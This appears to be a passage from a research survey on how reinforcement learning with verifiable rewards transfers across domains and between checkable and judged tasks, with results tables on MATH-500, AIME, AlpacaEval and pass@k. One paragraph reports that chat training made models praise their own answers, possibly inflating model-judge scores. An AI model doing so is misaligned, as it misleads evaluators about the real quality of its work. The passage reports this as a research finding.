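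SFT can still do damage when its examples are one-sided. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false theorems. After SFT on 1,000 examples, the share of true theorems that the model recognised as true fell from 27% to 0%. Further training by GRPO raised it to 65%, even though every theorem in that training was also false. A second version of the GRPO training gave partial credit for incomplete counterexamples. The resulting model found counterexamples just as often but recognised only 34% of the true theorems. The reward design therefore strongly affected a skill that neither version trained directly.

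### Code, puzzles and arithmetic games

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, code or logic puzzles. They ran each experiment on both the pretrained model and the instruct version, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions.

Training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, caused the largest loss. It cut the pretrained model's average score on two basic programming tests from 67.46% to 29.59%. The instruct version's score fell only from 72.87% to 70.54% after training on the same problems.

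An arithmetic game probably didn't erase most of the pretrained model's programming skill. Training on ordinary maths problems raised its HumanEval score from 70.1% to 82.0% but lowered its MBPP score from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests consist of short Python programming problems, so a real change in ability should have affected both scores similarly. However, only the MBPP prompts included worked examples, with three in each. Ren and colleagues even raised a programming score, from 37.5% to 43.8%, by training Qwen3-14B-Base with SFT on Countdown solutions with long thinking.

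Training on code raised the instruct version's MATH-500 score from 69.0% to 72.0% but lowered the pretrained model's from 56.4% to 50.8%. Li and colleagues looked at the pretrained model's answers and found that code training had made their format inconsistent, which kept the grader from finding correct answers.

Li and colleagues trained the pretrained and instruct versions of a model on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which every speaker either always lies or always tells the truth. The pretrained version's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, rose from 56.4% to 68.4%, and the instruct version's rose from 69.0% to 73.2%. But the pretrained version's programming average fell from 67.5% to 56.1%.

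Mixing subjects prevented some of the losses. Training on mathematics and puzzles together left the pretrained model's programming average at 44.9%, but adding code to the mix kept programming scores high. The three-subject mix had the best overall average, 56.6%, compared with 50.9% for the best pair. On puzzles, it scored 49.7%, compared with 62.0% for training on puzzles alone.

### Six subjects in the Guru study

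Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and "simulation" (predicting what a program does without running it). They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, each on 3,000 problems from a single subject.

Scores in mathematics, code and science improved considerably even when the training came from other subjects. Scores in logic, simulation and tables improved much less unless the training included those subjects. The researchers suggest that pretraining had covered mathematics, code and science so thoroughly that practice in almost any subject could bring those skills out. Training on other subjects also raised scores much more on the easier mathematics and programming tests than on the harder AIME and LiveCodeBench.

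These results may slightly overstate transfer. For each run, the team reported the checkpoint with the best average across all the tests, which favours checkpoints where the model had lost little ability outside the subject it was trained on.

Training on a filtered set of harder maths problems, instead of the full range, improved results in mathematics but worsened them on some easier tasks in other subjects. The AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, while the HumanEval score fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

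The team then trained a 7B Guru model on all 92,000 problems. It averaged 43.3% over 17 tests, compared with 35.4% for the best rival, which had focused on mathematics. On a set of logic-grid puzzles it scored 39.4%, while none of the three rivals exceeded 1%. On IFEval and LiveBench, the two tests that covered fields outside its training, it scored slightly below General-Reasoner, a rival trained mainly on science and mathematics. Its overall lead at this size therefore came from tests in the fields it had trained on. The 32B version scored 34.3% on LiveBench, compared with 28.8% for the better of its two rivals, but it only matched the top rival on IFEval.

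### Generated problems in Reasoning Gym

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) reported some of the largest gains in one subject from training on another. Their library contains more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time, and scores rose in 13 of the 16 pairs of training and test categories they reported.

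Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, but the model barely learned to play the games, so skill at them is unlikely to explain the gain. The model may instead have learned to reason for longer or to present its answers properly, which the training also rewarded. In a separate experiment, training on some games raised the score on an unfamiliar one only from 0% to 3.3%. The score on the grid puzzles known as ARC fell by about two points after training on either algebra or games.

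The team also trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, then tested them on established benchmarks. On the competition problems in MATH, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Both gained half a point on grade-school problems, which is less than the margin of error. The amount of transfer depended heavily on the starting model, even though the two models were the same size and were trained similarly.

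### Choosing training subjects by measured transfer

If some subjects transfer better than others, a developer could train on them more often. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method called Transfer-Aware Curriculum. They used six subjects with up to 1,000 problems each, mostly from Guru. Training Qwen3-1.7B on tables alone raised its simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics alone raised them by 5.0.

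Their method chooses a subject for each training step using two measurements:

- **Learnability** is the average size of the advantages in GRPO.
- **Transferability** is how closely a subject's gradient points in the same direction as those of the others. A gradient describes how a training step would change the model's weights.

The reason for comparing gradients is a simple approximation. If a step of size η follows the gradient gᵢ of subject i, then the training loss on subject j changes by about:

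−η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The loss on subject j therefore falls when the two gradients point in similar directions and rises when they oppose each other. The method scores each subject with a weight of 0.2 on learnability and 0.8 on transferability, then picks high-scoring subjects more often while still trying the rest.

Qwen3-1.7B averaged 33.9% across the tests with this method, 32.1% with a method that used learnability alone, and 31.8% with subjects chosen at random. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also scored 2.1 points higher with this method than with random choice. These gains are useful and require almost no extra computation, but the untrained Qwen model averaged 17.8%, so training on randomly chosen subjects from the six was enough to gain 14 of the 16 points. The tests covered the same six subjects, so the experiment shows a better way to choose among training subjects but provides little evidence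 about subjects left out of training.

Mathematics was among the least transferable subjects in this study, and the method chose it least often. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned so much mathematics in pretraining that more practice improved that skill without helping elsewhere. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found instead that mathematics transferred best of its four subjects, with a gain of up to 25.9 points on general reasoning, while training on the database language SQL lowered mathematics by 4.0 points. Its figures are provable bounds on accuracy rather than ordinary test scores, and it tested transfer to different subjects. No subject seems to transfer equally well across all models and tests.

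### Why the results clash

The starting checkpoint explains many of the disagreements. A pretrained model often scores badly because it doesn't do what the test asks, so almost any training can help. On logic-grid puzzles, Li and colleagues' pretrained model began at 0.3%, while the instruct version scored 31.5% without further training. Training on any one subject, including mathematics or code, brought the pretrained model to between 18% and 35%. Most of this apparent transfer only brought the model closer to the instruct version's level. The Guru team tried to avoid this problem by training until scores levelled off and repeating the experiments at 32B parameters, where the pattern was similar.

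The template, the fixed wording that surrounds each question, can affect scores more than any real change in skill. Li and colleagues trained the instruct version on puzzles using one template, then tested it with that template and others. It scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the training template and 1.8% with the usual template for Qwen models. A study that changes templates between training and testing could therefore report a collapse in mathematics scores where a study that keeps the same template would report a gain.

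Results also depend on when training stops. In Guru's run on harder maths problems, HumanEval scores held up for about 100 steps and then dropped sharply. When Li and colleagues trained the instruct version on logic puzzles, its Countdown score rose from 24.4% before falling to 2.5%. Both runs would have shown transfer if they had stopped earlier. In the SFT runs of Ren and colleagues, by contrast, early losses later turned into gains.

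The distance between subjects matters too, but researchers can't yet judge it reliably in advance. Algorithmic tasks and algebra both involve following exact procedures, which might explain the large gain in Reasoning Gym. It is less clear why training on tables helps with simulation more than training on mathematics does. Researchers could measure distance by comparing gradients or, for models that have finished training, by comparing task vectors.

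None of these reinforcement-learning experiments tested models on tasks that need a judge to score them. Even the tasks that Huan and colleagues call non-reasoning have reference answers or instructions that a program can check. Ren and colleagues did use a reward model to score open-ended answers from AlpacaEval, but they had trained their models with SFT. The average score rose from 0.53 to 1.42 after training on maths solutions with long thinking, and to 2.11 after training on the same solutions without it. The model trained without the long thinking got higher ratings but had learned far less mathematics, scoring 17.0% on AIME, while the model trained with it scored 66.0%. The higher ratings therefore probably came from imitating the teacher's clear writing.

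## Experiments that test transfer from checkable to judged tasks

Training a language model on mathematics with a verifier can make it much better at conversation, but most of that gain seems to disappear when the starting model can already answer users. The most careful evidence comes from Yin and colleagues, who trained copies of the same model on checkable or judged tasks and tested every copy on both. They concluded that transfer is asymmetric, because chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training improved conversation much less than chat training did. In other experiments, mathematics was also a poor substitute for chat training, but results varied on how much chat training helps with mathematics.

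### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

An ordinary comparison of RLVR with RLHF changes two things at once, because the two methods use different prompts as well as different rewards. Yin and colleagues varied them separately. Their main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, and went through 5,000 prompts 15 times with the same PPO settings. The prompts came from one of three sources:

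- competition problems in mathematics
- questions in many subjects, mostly science and engineering, with reference answers
- chat prompts, such as a request for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong

The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Chat prompts have no reference answers, so only the reward model could score them, which left five combinations. In the table, AIME is the average score on the 2024 to 2026 exams, and HumanEval tests programming. The last two columns are win rates against versions of GPT-4.

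| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
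| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All five kinds of training raised the mathematics and programming scores by similar amounts, but the conversation scores varied far more. On MATH-500, most of the gain came from better reasoning. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to 19.6% after mathematics training with the verifier and to 20.0% after chat training, while formatting errors never exceeded 2%.

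### How much transferred in each direction

One way to measure transfer is to compare the gain from training on another field with the gain from training on the tested field itself:

share = (score after training elsewhere − starting score) / (score after training on the field − starting score)

Mathematics training with the verifier raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 25.6 points, which is 45% of the 56.9-point gain from chat training. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71% of the gain from chat training. In the other direction, chat training raised MATH-500 scores by 7.6 points, which is 93% of the 8.2-point gain from mathematics training. On AIME, it produced 61% of the gain from mathematics training.

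The asymmetry therefore depends on the choice of tests. It is large when measured with AlpacaEval 2 and MATH-500, but with Arena-Hard and AIME, transfer is slightly stronger from mathematics to chat than from chat to mathematics. The AIME figure is also imprecise. Yin and colleagues trained one of their mixed configurations twice with different random seeds, and the two copies scored 14.4% and 12.9%. That 1.5-point difference is more than half the 2.6-point gap between the mathematics and chat copies.

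The chat prompts also covered more topics than the mathematics problems. About 4% of them (roughly 220 prompts) concerned mathematics or statistics, and 24% concerned technology and computing. The chat copy therefore received a little training in what the mathematics and programming tests measure, while the mathematics copy received none in ordinary conversation. This could explain part of the asymmetry, though 220 prompts without reference answers are not much mathematics training.

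### Whether the prompts or the reward matter more

The choice of prompts affected conversation scores more than the choice of reward. On the same mathematics problems, replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.4 points. Keeping the reward model and replacing the mathematics problems with chat prompts raised it by a further 26.9. Switching from the verifier to the reward model made more difference when the prompts were questions from many subjects, adding 12.7 points. Good answers to those questions can differ in how well they explain something, while solutions to competition problems leave less room for such differences.

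More checkable data did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, a released model trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many of the multi-subject prompts, scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

Yin and colleagues concluded that large conversational gains require a reward model, but they could not fully test this because they had no verifier for chat prompts. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a pretrained model, on 10,000 chat prompts, using programs to check its responses for keywords and stylistic features drawn from reference responses. Its average on five open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 31.1, compared with 28.8 when a reward model scored the responses. Chat training can therefore work without a reward model, as long as the programs check for some features of a good response.

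Jiang and colleagues also trained the model on 10,000 mathematics problems with an ordinary verifier, which raised the open-ended average to 22.6. That was 60% of the gain from chat training. Chat training raised the mathematics average from 46.1 to 49.8, which was 64% of the gain from mathematics training. The two shares are almost equal, although the researchers describe the mathematics-trained model as generalising poorly and the chat-trained model as showing positive transfer. The open-ended average is a rough measure because it includes IFEval, which a program marks, and mixes scores out of 10 with scores out of 100.

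### Learning to answer at all

As in the tests on checkable subjects, a pretrained model's low starting score could exaggerate the transfer. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the responses from Yin and colleagues' starting model reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training with the verifier. A model that learns to finish maths answers probably also learns to finish other answers, and a judge will prefer a complete response to one that is cut off.

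The timing of the gains fits this explanation. The mathematics copy scored 27.2% on AlpacaEval 2 after five passes through its data and rose only to 29.9% over the next ten. The chat copy rose from 42.4% to 61.2% over the same period. But the mathematics copy was also learning little more mathematics by then, so the plateau doesn't prove that greater mathematical skill would be useless in conversation.

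Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) found similar evidence when they tested released models on conversation in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They argue that skills from RLVR do not generalise well to open-ended tasks, citing among other evidence that models trained for mathematics scored below ordinary chat models. Three of the four mathematics models had learned mainly by imitating solutions. The fourth, SimpleRL-Zoo, was made by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 35.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 4.5% for the pretrained model and 37.1% for Alibaba's own instruct version. On WildBench, a set of real user requests scored from −100 to 100, it scored 4.9, compared with −65.8 for the pretrained model and 22.2 for the instruct version. Mathematics training thus greatly improved the model's conversation scores, but they remained below those of the version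 tuned for conversation.

Yin and colleagues also repeated four of their runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is a fairer test because this tuned model could already answer users. Mathematics training with the verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8% to 23.3% and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0% to 27.2%. Chat training raised the same scores to 35.1% and 45.9%.

Bhaskar and colleagues found even less transfer. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B by supervised fine-tuning on about 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one to write out a plan before responding and the other to respond directly. They then trained each version for 120 steps on mathematics problems with a verifier, on chat prompts with a reward model, or on an equal mixture. After mathematics training, the planning version fell from 29.7% to 28.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and from −1.6 to −1.8 on WildBench.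 When trained on chat prompts instead, it reached 52.3% and 38.1 on the same benchmarks.

The next table gives the transfer shares for these experiments and for Yin and colleagues' runs on a larger pretrained model. Where a study used two conversation tests, the table lists AlpacaEval 2 first, then Arena-Hard (Yin and colleagues) or WildBench (Bhaskar and colleagues). The last column uses MATH-500, except for Jiang and colleagues, who averaged six mathematics tests.

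| Study | Starting model | From mathematics to conversation | From chat to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, pretrained | 45%, 71% | 93% |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, pretrained | 43%, 59% | 90% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, pretrained | 60% | 64% |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 17%, 6% | 113% |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned, no thinking | −8%, 7% | 68% |
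| Bhaskar and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned, thinking | −5%, −1% | 10% |

Mathematics training gave the pretrained models 43% to 71% of the conversational gain that chat training did, but gave the tuned models at most 17%. This is the strongest sign that much of the apparent transfer is learning to answer at all.

Model family could also explain this difference, because the pretrained models in the table are all Qwen and the tuned ones are all Llama. The Llama models also learned less mathematics, so they may have had less to transfer. Mathematics training raised MATH-500 scores by 3.2 points in the smaller Llama model and by 5.9 points in the larger one with thinking, compared with 8.2 and 14.0 points in the two Qwen3 models. None of these studies gave mathematics training to both the pretrained and the tuned version of one model and then judged their conversation, which would help to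 separate the two explanations.

### From chat to mathematics in stronger models

The models in these experiments are weak at mathematics by current standards, so chat training might help them only with easy problems. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a test on much stronger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which had already learned from millions of worked solutions in mathematics and code. The developers trained them further with a 72-billion-parameter reward model on prompts that excluded mathematics and competitive programming. On the 2025 AIME, the 8B model rose from 71.6% to 75.1% and the 14B model from 81.1% to 81.8%. Their programming scores on LiveCodeBench rose more, by 10.6 and 9.2 points.

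The developers attribute these gains to shorter, less repetitive answers, which leave more room for reasoning within a fixed token limit. If so, chat training may have done more to help the models use skills they already had than to teach them mathematics or programming. Chat training also lowered the 8B model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 66.3% to 45.5%.

A reward model also seems to be less useful for training on hard mathematics than on easy mathematics. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that performance on the 2025 AIME dropped by 2% when mathematics prompts were left in this stage in an early experiment. In Yin and colleagues' runs on the 4B model, by contrast, training on mathematics problems with a reward model produced almost as much improvement as training with a verifier. Chat training may therefore become a poorer substitute for mathematics training as the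 problems get harder.

### Training on both kinds of task

A developer who wants a model to do well on both kinds of task can train it on both. Yin and colleagues mixed mathematics and chat prompts in equal parts and scored all the responses with the reward model. The 4B model reached 54.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 78.6% on MATH-500. When they scored the mathematics half with the verifier instead, MATH-500 rose to 81.0% but AlpacaEval 2 fell to 46.5%.

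Training in stages produced a similar compromise:

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Training on mathematics first gave the best mathematics scores of any 4B run, although the two-stage runs also had twice as much training. Both orders lowered scores on AlpacaEval 2 by at least nine points but did not lower them on Arena-Hard, so the two conversation benchmarks give conflicting evidence on whether mathematics training did any harm.

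The mixtures in the other two studies kept most of both gains. Jiang and colleagues' mixed run scored 51.9 on mathematics, the same as their mathematics-only run, and came within half a point of their chat-only run on open-ended tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues' thinking version scored 24.0% on MATH-500 after training on the mixture, close to the 24.7% from mathematics alone, but only 39.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 52.3% from chat alone. Each mixture contained about as many prompts as a single-subject run, so the model saw about half as many of each kind.

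Training on checkable rewards can also lower judged quality. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that training models to follow exact instructions with a rule-based verifier lowered their Arena-Hard scores, because the verifier did not measure the overall quality of a response. In the dedicated thinking models, adding a reward model's score whenever a response passed the check solved much of the problem.

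### How far to trust the judges

All the conversation scores so far come from language models, so Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reassess three of their 4B models. It gave much lower scores, but the chat copy still scored higher than the mathematics copy, by 21.9% to 8.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 40.5% to 32.8% on Arena-Hard. Gemini didn't score the starting model, so the exact transfer share can't be calculated for this judge. If the starting model had scored zero on AlpacaEval 2, the share would be 8.9/21.9, or 41%, and any higher starting score would make it smaller.

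Longer or more heavily formatted answers don't explain the gap either. When Yin and colleagues adjusted the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the chat copy still led the mathematics copy by 77.0% to 62.8%.

But two model judges can share a preference that people do not have. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example from fiction. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories without knowing which model had written which. The stories in each pair had the same premise, but one came from a reasoning model and the other from an ordinary model. The researchers also built a judge from several open language models and tuned it to agree with human ratings of earlier stories.

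| Comparison | Readers preferring the reasoning model | Model judge preferring the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5, automatic setting, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high setting, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |

The readers' overall preferences are all compatible with no difference. For R1, the 95% interval runs from 27.4% to 57.5%. Any two readers agreed on which story was better only 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance, although all seven agreed on a few pairs of stories where the gap was obvious. Readers found R1's stories more emotionally provocative than V3's 61.4% of the time, but tended to find them less engaging. The study used only 20 premises, so it could have missed a moderate advantage in either direction.

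These comparisons do not isolate the effect of RLVR, because R1's training went beyond checkable tasks and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many undisclosed ways. For transfer experiments, the more important finding is that the judge almost always preferred the reasoning model, whatever the readers thought. The judge tended to favour shorter sentences, which might explain some of its preference for GPT-5, but R1 and V3 wrote sentences of similar length. A study that relied on such a judge would have reported a large benefit from reasoning training that human readers did not notice.

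### Whether reasoning habits carry over to writing

If RLVR teaches a model to check its work and abandon bad approaches, those habits could also improve its essays. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this improvement by comparing thinking and non-thinking versions of several models. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 78.2 on WritingBench without thinking and 79.1 with it, while its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 24.6% to 73.9%. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 79.0 on WritingBench and 87.5% on AIME, compared with 78.8 and 43.9% for V3.1.

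The scales make this contrast look somewhat larger than it is. On WritingBench, only about 18 points separate the small Qwen3-4B from GPT-5, so a one-point gain means more there than on AIME, though it is still small. The Qwen3-8B comparison is only between thinking switched on and off, so it doesn't measure the effect of training.

Liu and colleagues then had a language model label the steps in the models' reasoning. On mathematics problems, the models often checked answers and backtracked, which helped them. On writing tasks, they mostly planned and rarely did either. The models seem to be able to check and backtrack without doing so on tasks where they haven't been trained to. Supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 writing examples full of reflection and revision raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 71.8 to 80.7. A distillation baseline reached 78.8, so reflection probably accounts for only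 a small part of the gain.

Bhaskar and colleagues also found that thinking can help with judged tasks if the model is trained to think on those tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 chat prompts with a reward model, once with a written plan before each response and once without. The version with planning averaged 44.0 on three chat benchmarks, compared with 35.8 without it. When they simply told the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think first, without this training, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 42.0% to 21.8%.

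In a blind human ranking of responses to 50 WildBench prompts, using models trained from Llama-3.1-8B, the version with thinking beat the version without it on 31 prompts (62%). A split that uneven could easily arise by chance. The chat training also made both versions praise their own answers more, for example by calling them comprehensive, and the increase was about twice as large in the version with thinking. This could explain some of its advantage with model judges.

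### Research judgement and longer work

Almost all these experiments tested short pieces of writing or single responses. Yin and colleagues limited responses in training to 3,072 tokens, used no separate thinking stage and did not test agents on long tasks. Their mathematics run lasted 60 training steps and took 2.6 hours on eight processors, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. A much longer run could produce more transfer or narrow the model further.

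*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) studies research judgement, a kind of judged work that matters over longer periods. It describes training a model to choose the better of two papers, using citations and similar signals from the research community as feedback. The model's judgement carried over to papers from later years and to fields absent from its training. A second model, trained to propose ideas with the first model's judgement as a guide, produced ideas that scored higher for potential impact than the baselines' ideas. These results are more hopeful than those from mathematics, but the training task was also closer to the tasks tested. The model practised research judgement from the start, with citation counts used to determine the correct answers.

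Released models are also improving quickly at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts fixed research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. A model that reached an expert's score with half the computing time for experiments counted as having twice the expert's "taste". By this measure, the best models have doubled their taste about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

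This growth is much faster than Greenblatt's impression of slow progress in taste would suggest, though he was describing judgement across many fields. It may not be a result of transfer, because *TasteVal* scores each attempt, so a developer could train a model directly on similar problems.

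## Whether the training adds skills or brings out existing ones

When Yin and colleagues trained a pretrained model on chat prompts without reference answers, its mathematics scores rose almost as much as they did after mathematics training. The model may already have been able to solve many of the problems and needed only some training to do so reliably. Most of the gain in short RLVR runs seems to come from making existing skills more reliable. RLVR can also enable a model to solve some problems it almost never solved before, but researchers disagree about how often this happens.

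The distinction matters for transfer. If the base model already has a useful habit, such as checking its results, many kinds of training can bring it out, and it may then appear on tasks the training never covered. A new skill learned from equations may only help with equations. However, bringing out existing habits can't help much in a field where the model learned few useful ones in pretraining.

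### Measuring what a model can solve

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@32 is 81%. After training, it solves one problem 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 30%, the average of 60% and zero. Its pass@32 falls to 50%, because extra attempts don't help with the second problem. The base model does better than the trained model when each gets 14 or more attempts per problem.

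In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. They then calculate the following for each problem and average the results:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it equals the true value on average over repeated experiments. Putting c/n into the earlier formula would give 44%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

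A model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would produce every correct answer. The claim that a model "can" solve a problem therefore only makes sense if it states the number of attempts.

### The claim that training narrows a model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR-trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem.

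In one of their own experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection, as well as on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Olympiad, pass@1 | Olympiad, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
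| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy and lowered pass@256 on the olympiad problems by less than a point. The next 300 steps added only 3.2 points of accuracy and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. On MATH-500, pass@256 hardly changed.

Yue and colleagues also listed which of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME each model solved at least once. The base model solved 23, and a version trained with RLVR solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a group of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

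Lucky guesses inflate pass@k in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed easily guessed problems and read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The base model produced at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could classify, and the trained model to four of six. Programming benchmarks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the full set of tests, showed much the same pattern.

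They concluded that RLVR makes a model find solutions more efficiently without teaching it new kinds of reasoning. In contrast, a 7B model distilled from R1, a stronger model whose solutions it was trained to imitate, scored above its base model at every k they tested.

### Gains that the totals hide

A model's pass@256 can stay the same during training even as the set of problems it solves changes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them during training, but it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total did not rise. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem solves it within 256 attempts only 40% of the time. But chance doesn't easily explain the result of a second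 experiment, in which limiting the updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a similar explanation. Training on hard problems can expand the range of problems a model solves, but the model also forgets how to solve some easy ones. This forgetting is severe in a heavily trained subject and slight elsewhere, so pass@k can rise on unfamiliar tasks even as it falls on familiar ones. A study that measured pass@k only in the trained subject would miss the improvement.

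Ordinary RLVR struggles with problems beyond a model's reach, because a group of answers that are all wrong provides no training signal for GRPO. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model solved rarely or never, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and then continued with GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new skills, and reinforcement learning may have made them reliable.

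Longer training is another proposed remedy. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, extra steps on the same 2,000 problems reduced what the model could solve, so length alone is not enough. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would eventually produce models that surpass the base model.

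The dispute continued through 2026, partly because researchers interpreted similar results differently. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked the 1B OLMo-2 model through 13 checkpoints on grade-school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They present this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge. That is fair for most of the problems, but by Yue and colleagues' measure, the rise in pass@256 is a slight expansion of what the model can solve. Their better evidence is that small classifiers, trained to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal state, worked about equally well at every checkpoint.

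### Pretrained and tuned starting models

Two studies of 4B Qwen3 models in 2026 reached different results at k = 32. Yin and colleagues started from a pretrained model, and pooled the 90 problems of three AIME exams:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 7.7 | 22.3 | 33.3 |
| After RLVR on mathematics | 14.3 | 28.4 | 38.9 |
| After RLVR on many subjects | 12.1 | 29.4 | 42.2 |

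Both trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts (k) up to 32. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started from a model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions, and compared three ways of combining skills from five fields in one model. Two methods fused specialists, while the third trained a single model on the data from all five fields. On the 2025 and 2026 AIME, the trained models led Alibaba's model by 4.5 to 6.9 points on a single attempt, but by k = 32 none of the three combined models was distinguishable from it.

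The choice of starting model could explain the difference. A pretrained model wastes many of its attempts, for example by rambling or failing to finish, and training that fixes this can raise pass@32 as well as pass@1. Wu and colleagues' starting model had already gained much of that benefit from earlier tuning. It scored about 50% on these exams, compared with 7.7% for Yin and colleagues' pretrained model.

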